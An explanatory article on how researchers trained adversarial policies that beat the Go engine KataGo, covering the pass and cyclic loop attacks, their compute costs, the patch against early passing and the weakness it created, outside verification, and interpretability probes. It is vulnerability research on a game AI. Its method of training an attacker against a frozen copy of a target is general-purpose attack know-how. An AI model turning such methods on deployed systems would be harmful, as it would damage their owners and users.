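# How exploitable weaknesses in openly released AI systems are found, reported and repaired

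## KataGo and what its open release gives an outside researcher

When developers release an AI system for anyone to download, outside researchers can search their own copies for weaknesses without asking permission, and so can people who mean to exploit what they find. How much good this does depends on whether someone confirms the weakness and tells the developer, whether the developer finds a repair that works, and whether the repair reaches people who still run old copies. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, has gone through these steps in public.

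KataGo plays far better than any human, yet it has lost repeatedly to an opponent that most amateurs can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained that opponent and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The opponent won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well.

### The rules that matter here

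In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures that group and removes its stones from the board.

A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because a stone played into one eye cannot capture the group while the other still gives it a liberty. An eye is false if the stones around it are connected only through that point, because the opponent can then threaten some of them and force their owner to fill it. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator gives the rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four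 points diagonal to it. The rule usually works, but it can fail for a group that loops back on itself, because the loop can supply the missing connection and let two eyes that look false keep the whole group alive.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. KataGo's training used the Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computers, which skip this agreement. Each side scores its stones on the board plus the empty points that only its stones enclose. A hopeless stone left inside enemy territory still counts for its owner, and the empty points around it count for neither side. White also receives about 7.5 points in an even game as compensation for moving second.

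### How KataGo chooses a move

Wu first released KataGo in February 2019. It extends the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself.

KataGo's neural network takes a board position as input and produces two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. Further outputs, such as a prediction of who will own each point at the end of the game, help the network learn faster. Wu also changed the network's structure by adding a mechanism that gathers information from the whole board within a single layer. In AlphaZero, each layer combined information only from neighbouring points, so information about a fight in one corner needed many layers to reach the opposite one.

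The network alone already competes with top professionals, and KataGo adds a search on top of it. The search starts from the current position and follows a path through the continuations it has already examined. At each position on the path it takes the move with the highest score. In the form that AlphaZero made standard, that score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average winning estimate from earlier looks at the move, P is the probability the network assigned to it, N counts the looks at the position, n counts the looks at this particular move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, while the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path. Each of these steps is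 called a visit. More visits mean stronger play, and Wang and colleagues estimated that with 4,096 visits per move, their version of KataGo was already much stronger than the best humans.

The formula also suggests how a blind spot can persist through a long search. Before the search has tried either move, one with P = 0.5 gets a bonus 500 times as large as one with P = 0.001, so the search may take a long time to try a strong reply that the network gives a very low P. If the network misjudges a whole family of positions, extra visits may mostly repeat the same error.

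KataGo trains by playing games against itself, searching at every move. The network plays better with search than without it, so training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices. The network also learns to predict each game's winner, and the improved network then plays the next round of games. After the equivalent of 513 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, KataGo was beating ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. By the time of the attack, training had used more than 15,000 such days.

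A program that trains by playing against itself keeps meeting an opponent able to punish its errors. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find the easy exploits first and train them away. They chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### What the public can download

Anyone can run KataGo at home, and many Go players study with it. In an August 2026 interview with Frank Lantz, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said it became popular because it estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game, while earlier programs gave only a chance of winning. Other software also builds on KataGo, including KaTrain, a free study program that comes with it.

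Wu still leads the development, but volunteers supply much of the labour and hardware. Morse counted 52 contributors on the project's code page. People who cannot program can donate time on their graphics cards to help train KataGo. Outsiders who find positions that KataGo misreads can post them in an online chat group, where developers collect them as training material.

The release goes well beyond a playable program:

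| Part of the release | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Engine and training code | Run the search at any strength, change how the program behaves, or build a new training method on top of it |
| Current networks | Play any number of games against the strongest version and record its move probabilities and winning estimates |
| Earlier networks | Follow KataGo's development, check whether older versions share a flaw, or practise on weak versions first |
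| Archived game positions | Study what the network learned from, or train a different network on the same material |

Wang and colleagues drew on the first three. They built their attack on KataGo's code, trained their opponent against successively later networks, and added a rule to one copy of KataGo to see whether the rule would stop their first attack. They could also identify their main target by its exact file name, so that anyone could test the same network. The creator of a small Go network called vibego used positions from the archive to train it to imitate a public KataGo network.

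Copying on this scale means that KataGo's maintainers can lose control over the programs derived from it. At a computer Go tournament in 2020, Wu's own entry finished ninth after losing three games because of time trouble, reduced computing power and an untested search method. Many of the other teams' programs developed from KataGo reached the last eight, according to an interview with Wu, 弈客's *丈夫贵兼济,岂独善一身*. If the original network contains a flaw, programs like these may inherit it, and each team decides when to adopt a repair.

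### Levels of access

How easily someone can find a flaw in a system depends on their access to it. With full access, they can read and change the network's parameters, the internal numbers set by training. With grey-box access, they can run the network on any input and see its outputs, but they do not use the parameters. With query-only access, they send requests to someone else's service and get back only what the owner chooses to return, such as a single move. The owner can also limit the number of requests, record them, or replace the system partway through an experiment.

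KataGo's release gives everyone full access, but Wang and colleagues used only grey-box access. Their result therefore applies wherever an attacker can run a copy of the target, which they point out includes commercial Go programs as well as open ones. They also assumed that the target does not learn during the contest. A downloaded network fits that assumption because it stays the same until its user replaces it.

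KataGo is open source, so anyone may download, run and change its code and trained networks. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters but may keep the code and training data private. Outsiders then have full access to the finished model but may be unable to trace how it came to behave as it does. A closed system is available only through its owner's service, if at all. Timbers and colleagues carried out a similar attack at about the same time, but on a proprietary copy of AlphaZero, which outsiders could not download to repeat the test.

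### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a good deal since the attack. The May 2026 notes for version 1.16.5 list experimental code for training transformers, the type of network behind large language models, but the playing engine could not yet run them. Transformer networks came into use that summer. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the commercial analysis service AI Sensei, reported stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

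The evidence is mixed on whether transformers help a network recognise a large loop. They might, because a transformer lets every point on the board draw directly on information from every other. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that a network combining transformer layers with older types of layer copes with circular patterns. But *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page by the researchers behind the attack, describes a transformer-based program of nearly superhuman strength that still lost to it. Neither experiment tested KataGo's own new networks.

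That July, KataGo also played a public three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world. Shin took Black and placed two stones before KataGo's first move. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

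Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July and the third by 11.5 on 21 July. His two handicap stones were worth about 18.5 points at the start (观察者网, 2026, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*). He therefore lost about 14 points of that lead in the second game and 7 in the third, as one would expect against a stronger player. These losses are only a rough guide to the gap between them, since Shin gave up some points on purpose to keep the position simple. On KataGo's side, Morse said that the organisers had toned down the settings that make it more aggressive in handicap games.

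Shin did not use the known weakness either. Morse, who analysed the games in public, told Lantz that it was "not at all part" of the wins. But KataGo's openness did help Shin prepare. In the second game he filled a corner with a long, complicated opening sequence, and by Morse's account he had memorised the correct responses from KataGo.

Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that human experts could learn their attack and consistently beat superhuman Go programs without computer help. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* was therefore too broad in calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, made the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and noted the handicap.

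### What makes a loss an exploitable weakness

An exploitable weakness is a failure that someone can cause deliberately and repeatedly without being the better player. Every Go program also makes ordinary mistakes, which strong players find. Shin, for example, has pointed out moves recommended by KataGo that he considers wrong. Most such errors lose a fraction of a point, and an opponent needs great skill to take advantage of them.

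Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, the adversary, that beats KataGo. KataGo beats strong human players, yet human amateurs beat the adversary. The relation is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the adversary had become a better Go player than KataGo, it would have beaten the amateurs too. Because it loses to them, its wins must come from something particular to KataGo.

Theory had led people to expect a different pattern at this level of play. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that among very strong players the better one should win. In idealised versions of self-play, training even converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training falls short of that ideal.

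In game theory, a strategy's exploitability measures how far it falls short of perfect play. It is the result the best possible opponent would get against that strategy, minus the result when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions, but any successful adversary sets a minimum. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and the players alternate colours, perfect play on both sides averages 0.5. An adversary that wins 97% of its games therefore shows an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

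An attacker could get a high win rate just by training a copy of KataGo for longer or giving it more time to search, so Wang and colleagues also measured how much computing power their attack used. Their adversaries needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

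## How the weakness was found by training an opponent against a fixed copy

David Wu, KataGo's creator, knew that Go networks misjudge looped groups before anyone trained an opponent to exploit this weakness. When the problem first came to light, in 2020 or 2021, he set up test positions by hand and checked what Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo predicted. Other teams had trained these networks independently by the AlphaZero method. Wu wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, that all of them made the same mistake as KataGo.

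The mistake seemed to matter very little. In the discussion under *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games. When one appears in professional play, it usually makes the Go news. Nobody had shown that a player could create such a position at will. Wu commented in another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, that the researchers' trained opponent was the first program to play for these positions automatically.

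Wang and colleagues learned of KataGo's weakness with loops only after their own program had found it. Their project began with a board position that one of them, Michael Dennis, had built to confuse KataGo. An appendix to their paper shows a hand-built position of this kind. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by joining them, which captures a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. A human can follow this rule easily, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The sequence is long, and a single mistake loses the game for Black.

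A position like that reveals a blind spot, but it doesn't give an opponent a way to win a real game, because KataGo might avoid the position. The researchers needed a program that could lead KataGo from an empty board into a position it misjudged, using only legal moves.

They also chose an engine, KataGo, in which the developer, Wu, had already repaired several known flaws. Go programs have long had trouble with ladders, chases across the board in which each side has only one sensible move at each turn. KataGo has a separate routine that reads ladders and passes the answer to the network. Another routine supplies the number of liberties each group has, and Wu added many variations of one notoriously complicated opening to the training games.

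### Training against a fixed victim

The method combines AlphaZero's training with an approach that Gleave and others used in 2020 against players in simulated robotics. One copy of KataGo, the victim, stays fixed, while a second program, the adversary, learns by playing repeatedly against it. The researchers adapted KataGo's public code, as one of them explained in the discussion under *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, so they already had a working system for generating games and training a network.

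The adversary learns only from positions where it moves next, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate its victim. In ordinary self-play, the same program plays both sides, so both sides' moves are useful examples.

The adversary's network starts with random parameters, because copying KataGo's would have broken the researchers' rule of grey-box access. They also thought copying might just produce a stronger Go player. The new network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the main target, and by the paper's measurements it needs about one forty-eighth of the arithmetic to evaluate a position. The adversary loses nearly every game at first, so it learns little from the results alone. KataGo's extra prediction targets help because the adversary can learn who ends up owning each point even from a lost game.

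The researchers also changed the search. KataGo's normal search uses one network to suggest moves for both players, which makes sense when both players are the same program. On KataGo's turns, the modified search runs KataGo's own network on the position and picks a move at random according to the network's probabilities. On the adversary's turns, it scores moves by the usual formula.

This lets the adversary plan a trap. Suppose a move wins only if KataGo answers it badly. A normal search would find the good answer and reject the move. If KataGo's network gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, the modified search follows it about nine times in ten and rates the move highly. The researchers needed grey-box access to KataGo to do this. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

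The prediction is exact only for a victim that does little or no search, because a victim that searches may reject its network's first suggestion. The researchers also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of its simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation in the adversary's search by the victim's number of visits, which is a factor of about 4,096 for a victim with 4,096 visits. They therefore trained with the faster version and used the exact one only for a few tests.

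The adversary still had to start as a beginner against a superhuman opponent. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, point out that self-play avoids this problem because the two sides are always equally strong. With a fixed victim, the team had to raise the difficulty in steps themselves. The adversary began against an early network from KataGo's archive and moved to the next when it won more than half its games. Once it reached the newest network, the team gradually raised the victim's visits, a search setting that anyone running the engine can change. Timbers and colleagues also raised their AlphaZero victim's search in steps, but they kept the same network.

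### The pass attack

In the first run, the adversary trained against a series of victims, from a network about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training to the newest one with a reliable strength rating. None of the victims used search, and without it the newest plays about as well as a top-100 European player. The finished adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network (99.9%).

The adversary wins by securing one corner, leaving the rest of the board to KataGo and placing a few stones in KataGo's area. A human would consider these stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the empty points around the stray stones don't count for KataGo, while the adversary scores its whole corner and wins.

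KataGo won three games in a sample of 250. It passed in the other 247 and lost them all. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a lead of about 134 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by about 86 points. The adversary's network predicted it would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%, so a network can learn to evaluate these positions. KataGo's network had probably been trained on too few like them.

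Much cruder programs could exploit the same flaw once someone knew about it. The researchers wrote one that played random legal moves near the edge and passed whenever passing would win. As White, it won 45% of its games against the newest network playing without search. The network from the start of the run lost every game to it and to a program that played random moves over the whole board. These programs mostly depended on the points White receives for moving second, whereas the trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

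People had found something similar before. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a former moderator of the Online Go Server described a cheat who had found how to make a bot pass too early and used the trick from several accounts. The moderator wrote to the bot's owner and heard nothing for several days. By then a second person had started using the trick, so the moderator shut down the related bots. The repair was fairly easy. The post does not name the engine.

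A little search also defeats the attack. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 88% of its games to an adversary that predicted its search exactly, but only 15% to one using the prediction that took less compute. At 16 visits the higher of these rates fell to 8%, and from 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. The paper's first abstract, which *Potential rank inflation on OGS* quotes, had reported that the adversary won more than 80% of games at 64 visits. The researchers repeated the tests for the second version with settings closer to those of actual matches, so the later, lower figures are more reliable.

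### A rule against early passing

To stop the attack, the researchers changed their copy of KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal move outside its own safe territory. Territory is safe in this strict sense if its owner would keep it even after passing every turn for the rest of the game. KataGo's code already included a function for a 1976 algorithm that identifies such territory. The researchers also barred their copy from playing inside its safe territory, since forced moves there could eventually destroy that territory.

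The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the copy patched with this rule. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, as the patched copy won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each. Human opponents would find the patched copy tiresome, though, because it plays on long after the result is clear.

The patch also created a new weakness. Sometimes two neighboring groups are in a standoff, which Go players call seki, where whichever player moves first loses stones. The right move is then to pass, but the patched copy isn't allowed to. In one example, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched copy plays into the standoff and loses by 25.5. The researchers found this weakness when they trained another adversary, this time starting from the parameters of an early KataGo network. It consistently beat the patched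 copy by setting up these standoffs, but lost to the original.

KataGo's developers later added their own workaround for a related problem in the search. If the network badly misjudges a position, further search can often correct the error. But when the search tried an unlikely pass, an immediate pass in reply could prevent or greatly delay that correction. The notes to KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training* call the workaround "a crude hack".

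### The second run and the cyclic attack

The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the team had made the patch to keep their adversaries from getting stuck on early passing. Training rewards the adversary for winning, so once one trick wins nearly every game, the adversary gains little by trying others. The researchers therefore had to block the first weakness to find a second.

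The new adversary was trained from scratch, starting against a much weaker victim, a 6-block network from early in KataGo's training. It progressed through 11 patched networks playing without search, then faced the newest network as its visits were raised in 17 steps from 2 to 131,072. From 2 visits onward, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before advancing to the next step.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, helped to analyse how the adversary's play changed during training. Early on it beat the weak networks by exploiting their poor reading of liberties, with no strategy that a human could describe. After about 220 million training steps it consistently beat the newest network when that network played without search. It would let KataGo build one huge group with few liberties, surround the group with stones that KataGo could capture at any time, and then capture the whole group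 when KataGo did not respond to the threat. Some of those groups formed loops, but most did not. This adversary still won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

By about 270 million steps, the adversary was aiming mainly for loops. In a typical game, it first makes a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a loop. The adversary then slowly encloses the loop from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere, apparently because its network overcounts the loop's liberties. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often with only one move to go. In one game that the team studied closely, the estimate rose above 90% before move 10. The adversary started closing in around move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the loop with a move that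 any human of its normal strength would find.

For a long time the loops failed against a victim that searched. The captures came too soon after the decisive mistake, and even a moderate search could see them coming. Only towards the end of training, near 500 million steps, did the adversary start setting traps that took longer to close. The strongest version came at 545 million steps. These are its results against the newest network, with the adversary at 600 visits throughout:

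| KataGo's visits per move | Wins against the original | Wins against the patched copy |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 games | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games | – |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games | – |

The adversary had trained only against patched copies, so its wins against the original show that it was not relying on a quirk of the patch. Its results improved a good deal after the team first published them. *Potential rank inflation on OGS* quotes an earlier win rate of 72.6% at 2,048 visits, from a version with less training. Even the final figures are a minimum, since more training or a better method might raise them.

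### Why more search helps but is not enough

An unlimited search would examine every possible continuation and never make a mistake, so more search must help eventually. To see how much it helps in practice, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and returned to the last position in each where it could still have saved the game. KataGo chose a correct move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

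The adversary partly made up for this with deeper traps. In a sample of 25 wins against victims with less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. In 25 wins against victims with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, and the difference is unlikely to be random. The team then picked five games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits at its last chance in each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

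A post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, evidently by Wu, explains that a low probability from the network need not by itself hide a good move from the search, because a single visit may be enough if the network correctly rates the resulting position as good. The move can stay hidden if the network also misjudges that position and the next few. For example, if a search gives the right move 1% of its visits at each of three steps in a row, only 10 of 10 million visits reach the position after the third. After a fourth such step, the chance of even a single visit is about one in ten.

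The falling win rates in the table also overstate how much KataGo's judgement improves. To save computation, the adversary predicts its victim's moves as if the victim did not search, and this becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. The team examined 50 games against a victim with 1 million visits. The adversary lost nine, and in five of those it reached a winning position but then let KataGo escape. When the researchers gave it a more exact prediction, it found the right move in all five positions, in two of them with only 10 simulated visits. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. A victim that searches more may also form fewer loops to begin with, without judging them any better.

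With only 50 games at each of the top two levels, the drop from 82% to 72% could also be chance. The 10-million-visit victim also ran 1,024 search threads to finish its games in reasonable time, and more threads tend to weaken play for the same number of visits. Few people could use that much search as a defence, because it takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

### What the search cost

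The researchers measured computing power in days on one V100, or GPU-days. KataGo's public records describe its last training run on private hardware as 14 days with 28 of these processors, 24 days with 36 and 119 days with 46:

14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6,730 GPU-days

Volunteers then continued the training on their own machines, and nobody recorded the exact cost. The network under attack had learned from about 2.36 times as much data as the one at the end of the private run, so Wang and colleagues scaled the total up to 15,881 GPU-days. They treat this as a minimum because the volunteers used larger networks and more search per game, although KataGo's practice of reusing stored results could upset the estimate. The two adversaries then compare with their victim as follows:

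Pass attack: 20.4 / 15,881 = 0.13%

Cyclic attack: 2,223.2 / 15,881 = 14.0%

The pass attack took 12 days of a single card's time on the newer A6000 processors that the team used for the first run, so someone with one good workstation could have found it in two weeks. The cyclic attack would have taken more than three and a half years on one of those cards, so finding it sooner required a laboratory's resources.

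Most of the compute for the cyclic attack went to the victim's search. The adversary played about 1 million games in training, less than 2% of the 56.6 million behind KataGo, but a game against a victim with thousands of visits takes far more compute to generate. A less ambitious attack would have needed much less. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's compute budget, the adversary was winning 64.6% of its games against the patched copy at 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6%, it was winning 94%. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days added less than two percentage points at that level, though they also prepared the adversary for victims with much more search.

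These figures cover only the training of the two final adversaries, not earlier experiments, the adversary that found the flaw in the patch or the researchers' time. A developer planning a similar test should therefore expect to need more than 14% of the system's training budget if the weakness is about as hard to find. An attacker who learns of the weakness afterwards can skip almost all of this work, since people could later play the cyclic attack without a computer.

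### When a search finds nothing

After the patch stopped the first attack, the team began to doubt that their method could beat the stronger victim. Gleave later recalled that they considered cancelling the second run but let it continue because they had idle graphics processors. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

If the researchers had stopped there, they could have truthfully reported that a simple rule blocked the attack and that a second search found no other weakness. KataGo would have looked repaired even though it still had the more serious flaw.

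A failed search is more reassuring if the search was likely to find any weakness that existed. Expert opinion gave little guidance. By Gleave's account, about half the people who commented on the project beforehand told him he was very unlikely to find such a weakness, and the other half said that weaknesses obviously existed and were not worth demonstrating. Suppose a tester starts with a 50% estimate that a weakness exists. If the search would catch an existing weakness 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 9%, but if it would catch one only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 44%. While the run was still failing, the team could not know which case was closer to their own.

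The adversary's win rate against a strong victim stayed near zero for most of the training, so the score margin was a better measure of progress. Against the patched copy at 4,096 visits, the adversary lost by gradually smaller margins before its win rate rose sharply. A developer who reports that a search found no weakness could publish the score margin over the course of training, along with the computing power used, so that others can judge whether the search stopped too soon.

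## How the finding was checked, disputed and explained

The first version of the paper, published in November 2022, covered only the pass attack. A Reddit user called xutw21 posted it for discussion, and many Go players objected that KataGo had won the games it was said to have lost. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, answered many of the objections, and David Wu also joined the discussion.

### Did KataGo really lose?

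Under the rules people normally use, the Go players were right. Two human players would agree to remove the adversary's stray stones, or play on until KataGo had captured them. A commenter who gave their rank as 6 dan, strong for an amateur, had never heard of the rules in question and called the research "completely worthless".

Some commenters wrongly assumed that KataGo had learned only human rules, so that the researchers had in effect switched to a different game at scoring time. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and its training games used a random mixture of rules. The researchers later added an appendix on this to their paper, originally titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. They had tested KataGo under rules at least as common in its training as any others. Wu estimated that these rules made up a few percent of the training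 data, or as much as 10 to 20% including variants whose differences should not affect the attack. The researchers had also switched off KataGo's optional features for games against people, including one that makes it pass sooner when the game looks nearly over.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who had not yet joined the team, raised a more technical objection. KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules makes an exception by removing a player's stones before counting if they lie inside territory that the opponent would keep even after passing on every turn. Pelrine suspected that KataGo had trained with this exception and then lost a test without it. Gleave replied that the test used the same exception, but that KataGo's territory did not qualify because the adversary could still have captured the stones around it if KataGo had kept passing. After going through the definition with Gleave, Pelrine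 agreed that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules" going on.

The effect of search also suggests that KataGo was making a mistake under its own rules. The search applies those rules whenever it reaches the end of a game, so a few dozen visits are enough for KataGo to find that passing loses. The network alone had not learned this, even though it trains by imitating the search.

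The researchers had therefore found a real fault in the network, but it mattered little in practice. One commenter's modest graphics card could run 200 visits a second, so about half a second of search per move would have stopped the attack. Wu thought the research was good overall but objected to the description of KataGo as near-superhuman at 64 visits. He wrote that this might be true in familiar positions, but there was no reason to expect it in positions as strange as these. He added that KataGo typically uses millions or tens of millions of visits per move in serious competition.

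Gleave asked one critic how much search KataGo would need to use for a win against it to be convincing, and suggested 600 visits or 10,000 to 100,000. The cyclic attack later won even when KataGo used more than 100,000 visits. It also avoided the argument about scoring, because the adversary wins by capturing a huge group, which counts under any rules.

Academic reviewers reached different decisions too. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, featured the early version in 2022. ICLR, another leading conference, rejected the paper. ICML then accepted it in 2023 and selected it for a talk. By then Wang and colleagues had added the cyclic attack, games played by a human, and a detailed account of the rules, so ICML reviewed a somewhat different paper from the one ICLR had rejected.

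### Checks by outsiders

Because KataGo was open, people who doubted the result could also test it themselves. The researchers published their code with instructions for running it, along with many game records, and gave Wu further records. Visitors to the project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, can replay games and see the engine settings. The page labels some of the games as hand-picked wins, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

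Wu at first confirmed only part of the pass attack. He found that the published positions made KataGo's network more inclined to pass, but he could not get KataGo to pass once it used even a little search. The researchers had reported wins at 64 visits, but the attack failed at that level in their own later tests, so Wu's doubts were largely justified. He and many others in the computer Go community later confirmed the cyclic attack.

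For a month, the researchers also let anyone play against their strongest cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly a novice's level. Outsiders could therefore check both that the adversary beats strong programs and that novices beat the adversary. A novice on the team had already beaten it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

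In the test against humans, the adversary planned its moves as if its opponents would reply like KataGo without search, so it may have played worse than it could have. The researchers doubt that this made much difference, since their adversaries often do poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine joined the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He tried it on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection with the researchers and was the strongest bot available there at the time. He won 14 of 15 games.

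Pelrine then gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won every game. The researchers point out that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer. He also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Even top professionals normally can't beat engines at that level.

A memorised winning sequence works only if the opponent repeats its moves. One Go player in the Reddit discussion gave the example of a program called SpringBot, which used so few openings that people could exploit the same one repeatedly. Its developers eventually added more variety, but the trick still worked whenever the bot chose the old opening.

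Pelrine's wins did not depend on repetition. He won as both Black and White, against bots that used different networks and amounts of search. In the nine-stone game, the bot's extra stones surrounded his small inner group from the start, so he had to adapt the plan. His own stones around the bot's loop had so many gaps that the bot could easily have saved the loop or captured important stones, but it did neither. By move 189 of one of the even games, the bot could no longer save its loop, but it played on until Pelrine captured the loop at move 237.

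Pelrine's games also show that a person can exploit the weakness. The trained adversary runs KataGo's network to predict its replies, and it might have relied on fine details of the stones' arrangement that mean nothing to a person. Pelrine had neither those predictions nor many practice games against each bot. He learned a general idea from the game records and applied it to new positions. Others have since done the same against KataGo and several other engines.

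### Wu's explanation

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's layers, most of which update each point on the board using only information from nearby points. To count a large group's liberties, the network must therefore pass information along the group from stone to stone. A simple method is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count from one side and pass the total to the next stone.

This works for a group with ends. For example, a row of 20 stones might have four liberties, two near each end. A middle stone with no liberties of its own receives a count of two from the left and two from the right, which gives the correct total of four.

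If the 20 stones instead form the outline of a square with six stones along each side, again with four liberties in all, counts can travel all the way around the group. After 19 steps, the same stone has received a count of four from each direction, for a total of eight. After a second lap, it has received eight from each direction, for a total of 16. The network the researchers attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for two laps of a loop this size.

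Suppose the opposing stones around the loop have seven liberties. The loop has only four. It will lose a race to capture, so its owner needs to act. A network that counts 16 liberties for the loop will treat it as safe and play elsewhere. KataGo has a separate routine for counting liberties, but it marks only groups with three or fewer, so it would not flag this loop.

Nobody has found these exact numbers inside KataGo, so the example shows only how such an error could arise. To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted. That is harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity, and large loops are so rare in ordinary games that training does little to teach it. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are common and span only a few points.

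The network may make a similar mistake with eyes, since the usual rule for recognising false eyes can fail on loops. In an interview for the podcast *All Things Go*, which Go Magic published in edited form, Wu said that people also make this mistake at first. Most understand it quickly once someone explains it, but a network seems to need many examples.

Tests with slightly altered positions support the idea that the loop itself causes the error. In a position from one of the researchers' games against KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the loop. This changes the score by at most one point and does not change the best next moves or any group's liberties or chances of survival, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu found the same pattern in his own tests. The error disappeared when he broke a loop but kept the inner group surrounded, so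 surrounded groups in general were not the problem.

In early 2023, Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the main idea. He was more cautious in the later interview, saying that people are "not entirely sure" why networks make this kind of mistake.

### Looking inside the network

The attack did not require access to KataGo's internal parameters, but the researchers used that access to look for the cause. They examined the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer calculates for a given position. An outsider could not do this with a system available only through its owner's service.

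*Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* describes an experiment comparing the attacked KataGo network with four earlier and four later ones, the two newest of which had trained on some looped positions. The researchers gave all nine networks the same looped position, without search. The activations of the two newest differed from those of the attacked network much more than the others' did. For the newest, the difference was small up to about layer 11, became pronounced at about layer 16 and was especially large from layers 21 and 22. Ordinary training over a similar period had not produced such a large change, so training on looped positions was probably responsible.

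The researchers then looked more closely at layer 26, which has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the whole board. Two or three channels differed across the entire board between the attacked network and the newest one. The same channels changed when the researchers ran the attacked network on the position with the loop broken.

The effect appeared in three pairs of positions, one built by hand and two taken or adapted from games. It was weaker in the pair where the looped group really was safe. As a check, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and the channels did not stand out.

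These channels evidently respond to loops, but that does not show that the network counts liberties repeatedly. The differences between networks begin before layer 26, so the channels may only carry forward an error that arises earlier. A more direct test would be to change the channels' values while KataGo evaluates a looped position and see whether its judgement improves. The researchers suggested intervening on these channels but did not report doing so.

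Wu's account also doesn't fully explain why KataGo misjudges some loops with one stone missing, because a simple count passed from stone to stone should stop at the gap. The researchers think the network probably treats these groups as complete loops, but they don't show how.

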